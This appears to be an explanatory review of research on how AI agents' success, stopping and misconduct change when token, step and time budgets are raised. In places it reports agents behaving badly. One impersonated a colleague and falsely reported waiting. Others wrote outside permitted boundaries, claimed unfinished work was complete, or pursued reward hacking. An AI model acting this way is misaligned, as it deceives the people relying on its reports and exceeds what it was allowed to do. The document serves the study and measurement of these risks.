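# How AI agent behavior changes when token, step and time budgets are raised

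## What is an agent's budget, and what could raising it show?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools such as a file editor or a web search, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or something stops it, often a budget. A budget is a cap on the text the agent may read and write, the actions it may take, the time it may run or the money it may spend. Companies set budgets to control costs, and evaluators set them so that test runs end. Both have reason to raise them as agents take on longer work.

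A larger budget matters for safety as well as for performance. An agent that fixes a bug, reports the fix and stops looks moderate. If that moderation comes from the model's own dispositions, it should survive a larger budget. If the agent stops only because of its budget, then with a hundred times as much it would keep pushing for a better result, perhaps by reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the test or the wording of the task instead of doing what was intended. The obvious experiment is to raise the budget and observe the agent, but quite different agents could react in much the same way, so what the experiment can show depends heavily on what else the experimenter holds fixed and records.

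### One task from first action to stop

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces the limits. The full record of one run on one task is a trajectory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with a small coding job in the documentation for its agent-building toolkit. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (auth.ts is a code file). In the first turn, the model asks to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second, the model reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all of them pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence. The scaffold then ends the run, as it does whenever a reply contains no tool call.

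That is a self-ended run, one in which the agent stops before any cap applies. A step budget, which limits the number of actions or turns, could have ended it earlier. With a cap of two turns, the scaffold would have stopped the run before the edit. With a cap of three, it would have stopped the run after the tests passed but before the report, because the closing message counts as a turn. Both would be budget-limited runs, even though the bug is fixed in the second. Anthropic also offers a cap in dollars. The software checks spending against this cap after each reply arrives, so the total can somewhat exceed the limit. With neither cap, the loop runs until the model finishes, which Anthropic warns can take a long time on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase".

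The remaining caps are on time and tokens (short fragments of text). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers both in its evaluation software, Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a time budget can count clock time or only working time, which excludes waits for a busy model server or a person's approval. Token budgets vary more because a scaffold normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. Inspect counts all the tokens involved in each call by default, but evaluators can set it to count only those the model writes. Anthropic has a budget that counts each piece of text once. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent audits code for security problems in three requests and uses 19,000 tokens on that count. Adding up the input and output of every request would give nearly 36,000 for the same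 work. A reported budget of a million tokens is therefore incomplete unless the study also specifies which tokens it counted.

Inspect still scores a run that reaches a cap, nearly always as "incorrect". Under a tight cap, a low score can therefore reflect both agents that could not do the task and agents that ran out of budget. Some of the gain from a larger budget comes from letting agents finish runs that the cap would have cut off.

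### What the agent knows about its budget

These caps are mostly enforced budgets, meaning the scaffold ends the run at the cap whether or not the agent knows about it. A stated budget is a limit the agent can read, either in its instructions or on a running counter. Anthropic's task budget is stated, because the model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic describes this budget as advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate hard limit cuts off any single reply that gets too long. In the security audit, the countdown starts at 100,000 tokens, and the agent submits its report with about 81,000 left.

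If an agent cannot see its cap, raising the cap does not change what it does before the point where the old cap would have stopped it, apart from chance variation. The higher cap only extends runs that the old one would have cut off. If the agent is told its budget, it may plan differently from the first step. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares this to a person who would choose one strategy for a day's work and another for a week's. Scores taken at different points along one long run therefore match scores from separate runs at different caps only if the agent's behavior depends on what has already happened in the run and not on the budget it expects. METR considers it unclear how large the effect of this expectation is.

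Being able to read a budget figure also doesn't mean an agent will use it well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how strong an agent was overall and how well it estimated the budget it still needed. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that telling search agents more about their limits changed when they stopped but not what they stopped on.

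Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much a model may think before each reply. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) limited thinking and total tokens separately in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiments, a model could use up to 16,000 tokens to think before each reply, and the whole run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Raising effort under a fixed token budget leaves room for fewer steps. If an agent then cheats more, that is evidence about the effect of extra thinking, not of longer runs.

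### Maximizers, satisficers and the test

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who ends an apartment search on finding one that is good enough. A satisficer is an agent that stops once an outcome is good enough by some threshold, while a maximizer keeps seeking a better outcome as long as it has the means.

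Suppose an experimenter raises an enforced cap from 100 steps to 1,000 and keeps the model, task, scaffold and reasoning effort fixed. If only the cap was stopping the agent, it should now keep trying to improve its work until it nears 1,000 steps. If the agent stops on its own after about 60 steps, the new runs should still end near 60.

The task has to leave room for improvement. Once the tests in auth.ts pass, the score can't go any higher, and a maximizer has little reason to continue except to check its work. A request to improve a codebase has no such ceiling, so the two types of agent should behave differently on it. If spending is counted as a cost, each agent also has a best level of spending, as METR sets out in its review of capability metrics, beyond which a higher score is not worth the money. An agent that weighed costs in this way would stop early while still maximizing its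 score net of cost. Unused budget is therefore evidence that an agent is not pursuing the score regardless of cost, but it does not establish that the agent works to a threshold. Theories of bounded rationality disagree about how much working to a threshold differs from maximizing net of cost.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They capped web-search agents at 10, 30 or 100 calls to each tool. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard research questions, the average number of searches rose from 7.9 to 13.8 when the cap went from 10 to 30, but only to 14.2 when it went to 100. The cap of 10 had clearly been limiting the agent, while the cap of 30 mostly had not. Liu and colleagues attribute the early stops to agents that considered their answer sufficient or were stuck. An agent that considers its answer sufficient has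 met its own threshold, whereas a stuck agent may have reached the limit of its ability, and average spending doesn't distinguish between the two.

McFadyen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Where success stays flat as the budget grows, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the set-up may have failed to draw that ability out. When they gave agents no feedback on their answers, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of their five main benchmarks ended with tokens left over. The scaffold ended these runs, stopping each one when a second model judged three or more submissions to be equivalent in meaning. The agents had run out of new answers, but it is unknown whether they would have stopped on their own.

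Heavy budget use is just as ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for its remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. With more turns, it would most likely have kept waiting, yet judged by budget use alone it would look like a determined maximizer. The paper also points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run often reflects error. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, gives the example of an unattended coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

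Sometimes an agent keeps working because its scaffold prompts it to. Inspect's standard agent ends a run by calling a submit tool. If the model replies without calling any tool, the scaffold sends a message asking it to proceed to the next step, or to submit if it believes it has completed the task. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* justifies this message by noting that models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. McFadyen and colleagues went further, with a scaffold that responded to each answer by inviting the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach. In runs without feedback, only the token cap or the repetition check could end the run. This is a reasonable way to find out what models can do, but token use under such a protocol is not evidence about whether the agent would have stopped on its own.

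When an experimenter raises the cap on a task that leaves room for improvement, these accounts predict the following.

| What governs the agent | Spending | Success | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cap (a maximizer) | Rises with the cap | Rises while legitimate gains remain | Rises, perhaps faster than the number of steps once legitimate gains run out |
| Its own stopping point (a satisficer) | Flat once the cap lies beyond that point | Flat | Flat |
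| The limit of its ability | Flat if the agent gives up, rising if it keeps trying | Flat | Flat if it gives up; may rise if it keeps trying and only cheating would still pay |
| Purposeless looping | Rises with the cap | Flat | Rises with the number of steps, mostly by accident |
| A scaffold instruction to continue | Rises, but falls back without the instruction | May rise | Rises with the added steps |

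Spending alone is a poor way to tell these explanations apart, but it works better when measured alongside success. An agent that spends ten times as much and achieves nothing more is either looping or facing a task beyond its ability, and reading the trajectories will usually show whether it was trying anything new. Removing the instruction to continue tests whether the scaffold caused the extra spending. When an agent leaves budget unused, a useful test is to ask it to continue. Liu and colleagues did this by telling the agent, each time it proposed an answer, that it still had tool calls left. Accuracy rose and then leveled off, so in at least some cases the agent had stopped before doing as well as it could.

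### More steps, or a higher rate per step

Misconduct needs separate treatment, because bad acts become more common in longer runs even if the agent stays exactly the same. Suppose that at every step an agent has a constant chance *h* of doing something harmful, such as deleting a file it has no business touching. The chance that one step is clean is 1 − *h*. If the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are clean is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one harmful act is

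1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

For *h* = 0.0001, this comes to about 1% at 100 steps, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. An evaluator would find harm about 63 times as often in the longest runs as in the shortest, even though the agent's disposition had not changed.

A change in disposition would appear as a rise in *h*. If 30% of the 1,000-step runs contained a harmful act, where the constant rate predicts 10%, *h* would be about 0.00036, between three and four times the original. Comparing steps by their position is even more informative. When the agent cannot see the cap, the first 100 steps of a long run should resemble a 100-step run, so any excess in *h* has to appear later. When the agent can see the cap, a difference between the two runs within the first 100 steps would suggest that the budget itself had changed the agent's behaviour.

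Toby Ord applied the same mathematics to ordinary failure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute that a task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded from further analyses that the rate of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates produces the same curve.

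Zhao writes about failure, but the same problem applies to misconduct. Suppose half of all tasks offer no chance to do harm and the other half carry a 0.001 chance of a harmful act at each step. About 5% of 100-step runs will contain a harmful act, which implies an average *h* of roughly 0.0005. About 50% of 10,000-step runs will contain one, which implies 0.00007. The rate appears to fall to a seventh, even though no agent's behavior changed at any step. An average like this could also hide an agent whose conduct really had worsened. Zhao's remedy is to run each task repeatedly and use the agreement between runs to estimate how much tasks differ. On one release of METR's data, this suggested that the chance of failure rises within a task for five leading models, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. On a newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its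 human completion times. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. Raising the budget on a fixed set of tasks is one way to do this.

*h* combines the chance that a step presents an opportunity for harm with the chance that the agent takes it, so even a real rise in *h* may only mean that opportunities became more common. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows how much opportunity matters. Averaged over 16 models, agents wrote to places outside their permitted boundary in 0.5% of runs in a version of the environment without hazards, and in 24.5% of runs in a version with a boundary hazard. Fewer than 1% of runs reached the cap of 70 steps, so running out of steps cannot explain the gap. If agents encounter live systems or other people's files more often in the later stages of a long task, *h*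 will rise for the same reason.

Lost instructions have a similar effect. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific early instructions may be lost. An agent that read a prohibition at step 1 but can no longer see it at step 3,000 may break it without having become more willing to break rules. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software reinserts with every request. Experimenters can do the same, and can count opportunities for harm as well as harmful acts. If the agent then takes a growing share of those opportunities while it can still see the rules, a change in disposition becomes the more likely explanation.

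## How much more do agents achieve with a larger budget?

Agents usually achieve more with a larger budget, but the gain depends heavily on the task and the model. The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI, who gave agents far more tokens than evaluators normally allow and recorded when each success occurred.

### The UK AISI study

The main experiment, from June 2026, covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains changes to make to real software projects. FrontierMath contains research-style mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic subjects, and HealthBench contains medical conversations with a scoring guide written by doctors.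 The cap was 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three.

McFadyen and colleagues also used hacking data that UK AISI had already collected. The data cover 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and The Last Ones, a long simulated attack on a company network. The cap was 50 million tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones. Including these two benchmarks, the study covers 12 models, the newest of which is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026.

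Whenever a conversation in the main experiment passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarize the older turns so that the run could continue (context compaction). Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, they got no feedback beyond the message "Your answer has been saved". In the other, they learned whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Every model attempted every task five times in each condition.

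From each run, McFadyen and colleagues took the best score the agent ever reached and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. If run *i* has a best score of *s*ᵢ and first reaches it after *κ*ᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative success curve is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all the runs. Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task under a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs solve it, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 9 million tokens, and the other two don't. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long runs thus gives an estimate of the success rate at every smaller cap, provided the agent would have worked the same way under that cap.

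Because each run keeps its best score, the curve can never fall. An agent that submits the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still counts as successful. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers. The curve is best understood as showing what an agent can produce within a given budget if somebody else picks its best attempt.

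### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their caps with success at the budgets that published evaluations typically use, to see what those evaluations miss. The TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards limit clock time or turns, so the researchers estimated the equivalent in tokens from their own runs and used the top of the range. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

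| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

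The raw gains make TerminalBench look nearly as flat as SWE-Bench Pro, but its budget rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase it comes close to FrontierMath, and at the cap all six models were still improving. HealthBench is the opposite case. Its budget grew more than 600-fold and almost nothing happened. (The usual budgets for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam count only the tokens a model writes, so those two ratios are rough.)

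The starting budget matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So software agents do need millions of tokens, and the largest published budgets already provide them. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed about 60 published sources on these benchmarks and found no stated token limit in roughly 70% of them.

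The averages also hide large differences between models. The gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models, leveled off early on those problems, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. Across the benchmarks, newer models did better mostly because they solved tasks that older ones could not and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only some benchmarks. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

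### Why checkable work gains most

AISI explains the uneven gains by arguing that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. An agent that sees an attempt fail has a reason to try something else and some idea of what to change.

Comparing the two feedback conditions partly tests this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents have no tools and so no outside evidence that an answer is wrong, answers after the first raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. McFadyen and colleagues found no clear effect on eventual success for the other three benchmarks. That makes sense for TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where agents can run programs and find many errors themselves. Feedback did seem to speed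 up the search on TerminalBench, where agents needed five submissions to reach 90% of the available gain with feedback and 14 without it.

HealthBench fits this pattern less well, because agents there saw their score after each answer and still gained little from a long run. But the score was only a total and didn't show which of the doctors' criteria the answer had missed. Feedback probably has to be informative for agents to benefit from a longer run.

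A larger budget can also be divided among several runs instead of being used for one longer run. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total number of tokens among ten shorter, independent runs and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, average success rose from 42% to 61%. Grading errors cannot explain the increase, since the language model that marked the answers accepted a wrong one only about once in 2,000 times. Agents in a single long run apparently got stuck on an approach that a fresh start would have avoided. If an agent's success rate stops rising as its runs get longer, that is therefore weak evidence that it has reached the limit of its ability.

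The jump on HealthBench was even bigger, from 50% to 78%, but that figure is less reliable because the grader is noisy. In a check against stronger graders, it had scored about one answer in six well above what the answer deserved. McFadyen and colleagues reply that the errors go both ways and cancel out. That holds for an average, but picking the best of ten scores favors answers that were scored too high.

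On the benchmarks with a working environment, restarting helped much less, raising scores from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. These models can apparently recover from a bad start within a run, and capping run length hurts their performance more than it hurt their predecessors'.

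### Hacking tasks and time horizons

The steadiest gains come from hacking, where the target system shows whether an attack has worked. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens raised it about as much as going from 2 million to 4 million, but took more than ten times as many extra tokens.

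Even so, the runs were cheap, costing about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit and never more than $60. Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, because very short runs rarely solve anything, and falls as the budget grows. It eventually rises again, when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

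The Last Ones shows that a token cap can completely hide an ability. The agent must work through a simulated corporate network, steal login details, and take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those able to finish with more. Two of the five models tested leveled off before reaching the 100-million-token cap, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

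A fixed cap limits agents most on long tasks, which need more tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would take. The two rose together, though with a lot of scatter. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one.

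This affects a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models on its hacking tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times as large therefore buys a horizon about 7 times as long. If the horizon *H* grows as a power of the budget *B*, so that *H* is proportional to *B*^*a*, then

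*a* = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65.

At that exponent, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 57%, and doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times the budget. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same budget range, which gives an exponent of 0.60. Two rounded endpoints can't establish that the relationship is a power law, so extrapolating to a billion tokens would be rash. Still, the gains within this range are substantial, and evaluators who cap the budget at 2.5 million tokens can easily miss them.

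The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the year before the analysis, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra budget. The newest model in these comparisons is from April 2026, so if this pattern has continued, the figures understate how much a large budget would help models from late 2026.

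### Runs of up to a billion tokens

Software projects have used even larger budgets. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that the research group built with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and test its own version against examples, but it never sees about a third of the final tests. In the original study, each attempt could use up to a billion tokens, though the largest programs had a different limit. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on its public leaderboard.

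Given a large budget, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. It also notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, which would have stopped this run soon after it started. One attempt at a larger program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

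Longer runs did not guarantee success. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. The benchmark's developers, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Memorization may explain some of the success, since the programs are public and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI doubts that it explains most of the success, because agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did.

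These results show that agents can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens productively. They do not measure how much the budget itself contributed, which would require success rates for the same model on the same programs at several caps. Spending and success can be only loosely related. In *SWE-Marathon*, a similar benchmark, Desai reports that agents used an average of 31 million tokens per attempt at 20 large software projects, and 877 million on the longest attempt, but the best agent's completion rate was 26%.

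### When a larger budget adds nothing

A group of government AI institutes doubled the token budget on a hacking benchmark and found almost no benefit. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-source models, labeled E and F, on the 40 professional-level tasks of Cybench. Model E hit the cap of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but raising the cap to 5 million hardly improved its success rate, which had leveled off before 1 million.

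The trajectories suggest why, since Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29% of its runs. Seah and colleagues conclude that it was using its tokens on an inefficient strategy. Hitting a cap often is therefore not evidence that the cap is limiting the agent's performance.

UK AISI found large gains on very similar tasks, so the difference probably lies in the models. AISI observes that extra budget rarely helped until recently, because agents lost track of their progress and recovered poorly from failures. On hacking tasks, it dates the change to the November 2025 models. The joint exercise also tried only one doubling, which should add only a modest amount if AISI's pattern holds. But the curve was already flat at 1 million tokens, so there is little reason to expect more from a third or fourth doubling.

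Beyond some point, more steps may stop helping or even do slight harm. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that directs a simulated robot arm to pack objects into a cupboard and learns from its mistakes while it works. It scored 51.5% with a limit of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The score rose between 30 and 50 steps because the agent often ran out of moves at 30 before it had placed everything. Hong and colleagues attribute the later decline to aimless exploration and accumulating errors, but a drop of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Unless the agent can see its limit, a real decline would require moves after the 50th to undo earlier placements. That can happen in a cupboard, but a cumulative success curve would not show it.

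Another experiment by the same team gives stronger evidence that extra steps alone can fail to help. On household tasks, the team tripled the number of steps for a basic version of the agent that neither weighed up alternative actions nor learned during the run. Its success rate went from 8.8% to 8.5%, as it kept revisiting the same places and repeating the same failed placements. The full version, which did both, succeeded on 33.7% of tasks. It took about three times as long per step, so it had roughly as much time as the basic version with triple the steps. The additional time helped only when the agent used it to choose better actions and learn from failures.

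### Ability without a view of motive

If success rates rise with budget, that is good evidence that a lower cap understated the agent's ability, but not that the agent chose to continue. In UK AISI's main experiment, the scaffold, not the agent, controlled when each run ended.

Even if agents could stop freely, the curve could not distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer. On a task with a single right answer, a satisficer that accepts only a correct solution keeps working until it finds one, as a maximizer does. If the two are equally capable, they reach the answer after the same number of tokens and produce identical curves. They would differ only in what they did afterward, which cannot affect the curve because they have already given their best answer.

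Success curves also don't show how the agent succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues credit any submission that passes, so a run that passed through reward hacking would raise the curve as much as an honest solution. Part of the gain from a larger budget could therefore come from exploits that take a long time to find. To guard against this, MirrorCode's developers score the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, and an agent that has only memorized the visible answers fails the hidden tests. They also tested an agent that they had told to cheat its way to a high score, and no attempt succeeded against the current version.

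## With budget to spare, do agents stop on their own?

Agents usually stop well before a generous budget runs out, and often before they have done as well as they can. This holds for both short questions and research tasks that allow ten hours or more. An agent may stop because the result is good enough, because it wrongly believes the work is finished, or because it has nothing left to try. Only the first reason makes it a satisficer. The other two could become rarer as models improve.

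### When the agent cannot leave

McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each run in their main experiment ended. The table covers the runs without feedback and shows how much success rose after the agent's first answer.

| Benchmark | Ended by repeated answers | Ended by the token cap | Gain after the first answer (points) | Answers needed for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100% | 0% | 12.7 | 3 |
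| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 9.3 | 12 |
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 12.7 | 4 |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 8.4 | 14 |

(HealthBench gives partial credit, so its gain counts an answer as successful if it beat the median score.)

These agents could not end a run themselves, and the scaffold's check for repeated answers was hard to trigger by accident. It counted only submissions made in a row, so on the two software benchmarks, running a single command between answers reset the count. (On FrontierMath, agents could run calculations between identical answers and still trigger the stop.)

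A software agent whose run ended this way had a working computer and had just been asked again to reconsider, yet it resubmitted the same thing without checking anything. The agent seems to have considered itself finished, but resubmitting was also its only way to indicate that. The data therefore show that agents converge on an answer, but not whether they would have chosen to stop there.

Far more runs reached the cap on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this to longer attempts, with more commands to run and results to inspect. The cap was also a third as high as on SWE-Bench Pro. Even so, about two-thirds of TerminalBench runs ended with the agent repeating itself.

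Agents could often produce a better answer than their first, and success would have been between 5 and 13 points lower if every run had ended there. The evidence is strongest on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers, so the gain does not depend on someone picking out the best one. Repeated requests to look again raised success by nearly 13 points, mostly within four answers. Newer models gained less from extra answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they solved more tasks at the first attempt, but a trend across six models is weak evidence.

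### When the agent can leave

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study now mainly of historical interest, agents that were free to quit did so early. Agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025 were asked to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, a job that takes a human expert at least several days. Each agent had 12 hours and could end its run at any time. It never saw the marking scheme, which divided the papers into 8,316 requirements.

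Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming that it had either replicated the whole paper or met a problem it could not solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and no other model scored above 6%. The work was often thin. Each agent had to submit a script to rerun its experiments, and these scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average.

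Starace and colleagues then removed the option to end the run and instructed three of the models to work through the task piece by piece. o1's score rose to 24.4% and the smaller o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%. Because they made both changes at once, the gains cannot be attributed to extra time alone, and Claude's fall suggests that the new instructions had a large effect. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to end the run without changing the instructions.

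In a longer test, o1 worked for 36 hours on four of the papers, and its score mostly leveled off after the first hour, even though there was plenty left to do. If the same was true of the other papers, most of the improvement from 13.2% to 24.4% must have come from the first hour. In that case, either o1 had been quitting within the hour, or the new instructions made it more productive during that hour. Human researchers started more slowly and overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1.

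*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later capped both kinds of agent at one hour in its tests on a coding-only version of the benchmark, because PaperBench had found little improvement after that. The cap saved money, but because it was based on o1, it would hide any improvement that a newer agent made in its second hour.

Newer agents achieve more in long research tasks but still leave much of their time unused. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 10 hours and one powerful processor to train a small language model for a particular test, such as school mathematics or writing code. The goal was the highest score, and agents could run a script to check the time remaining. Most stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes on average at medium reasoning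 effort. Even GPT-5.2, one of the best performers, left much of its time unused.

The agents that stopped early still had room to improve. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the general-use versions trained by the small models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Those developers used far more computing power, so 51.1% may be out of reach in 10 hours. But *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 under the same limit, so 10 hours was enough for much better results than the agents that stopped early achieved.

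Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents raised the average from 7.5% for the untrained models to between 10% and 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped benefiting from a higher limit at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to benefit up to 10 hours. When the researchers doubled the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped before 10 hours, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. Both a satisficer and an agent that had run out of ideas would stop early like this. Scores from the abandoned runs might have helped to tell the two apart, but Rank and colleagues don't give them.

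Rank and colleagues think the agents would have done better by continuing, because among agents using the same scaffold, those that worked longer scored higher. But this compares different models, and a more capable model may both score higher and find more that is worth doing. Results were mixed when the same model was compared at different levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex's working time rose from 53 to 99 minutes and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's working time rose from about four hours to about five and a half, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Effort and time changed together in both cases, so neither result isolates the effect of a longer run.

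Hours are also a crude measure of persistence on these tasks, because much of the time is spent waiting for training to finish. In one run of 9 hours and 20 minutes, Opus 4.5 lost most of the first six hours to a training job that timed out. It then switched to a much smaller set of examples and raised the trained model's score on a coding test from 0% to 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained the model once more and reached 37.3%. The number of attempts is a better measure of how hard an agent tried. Opus 4.6 typically wrote between three and eight versions of its training script for each task, and sometimes more, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two, so its short runs were often close to a single attempt.

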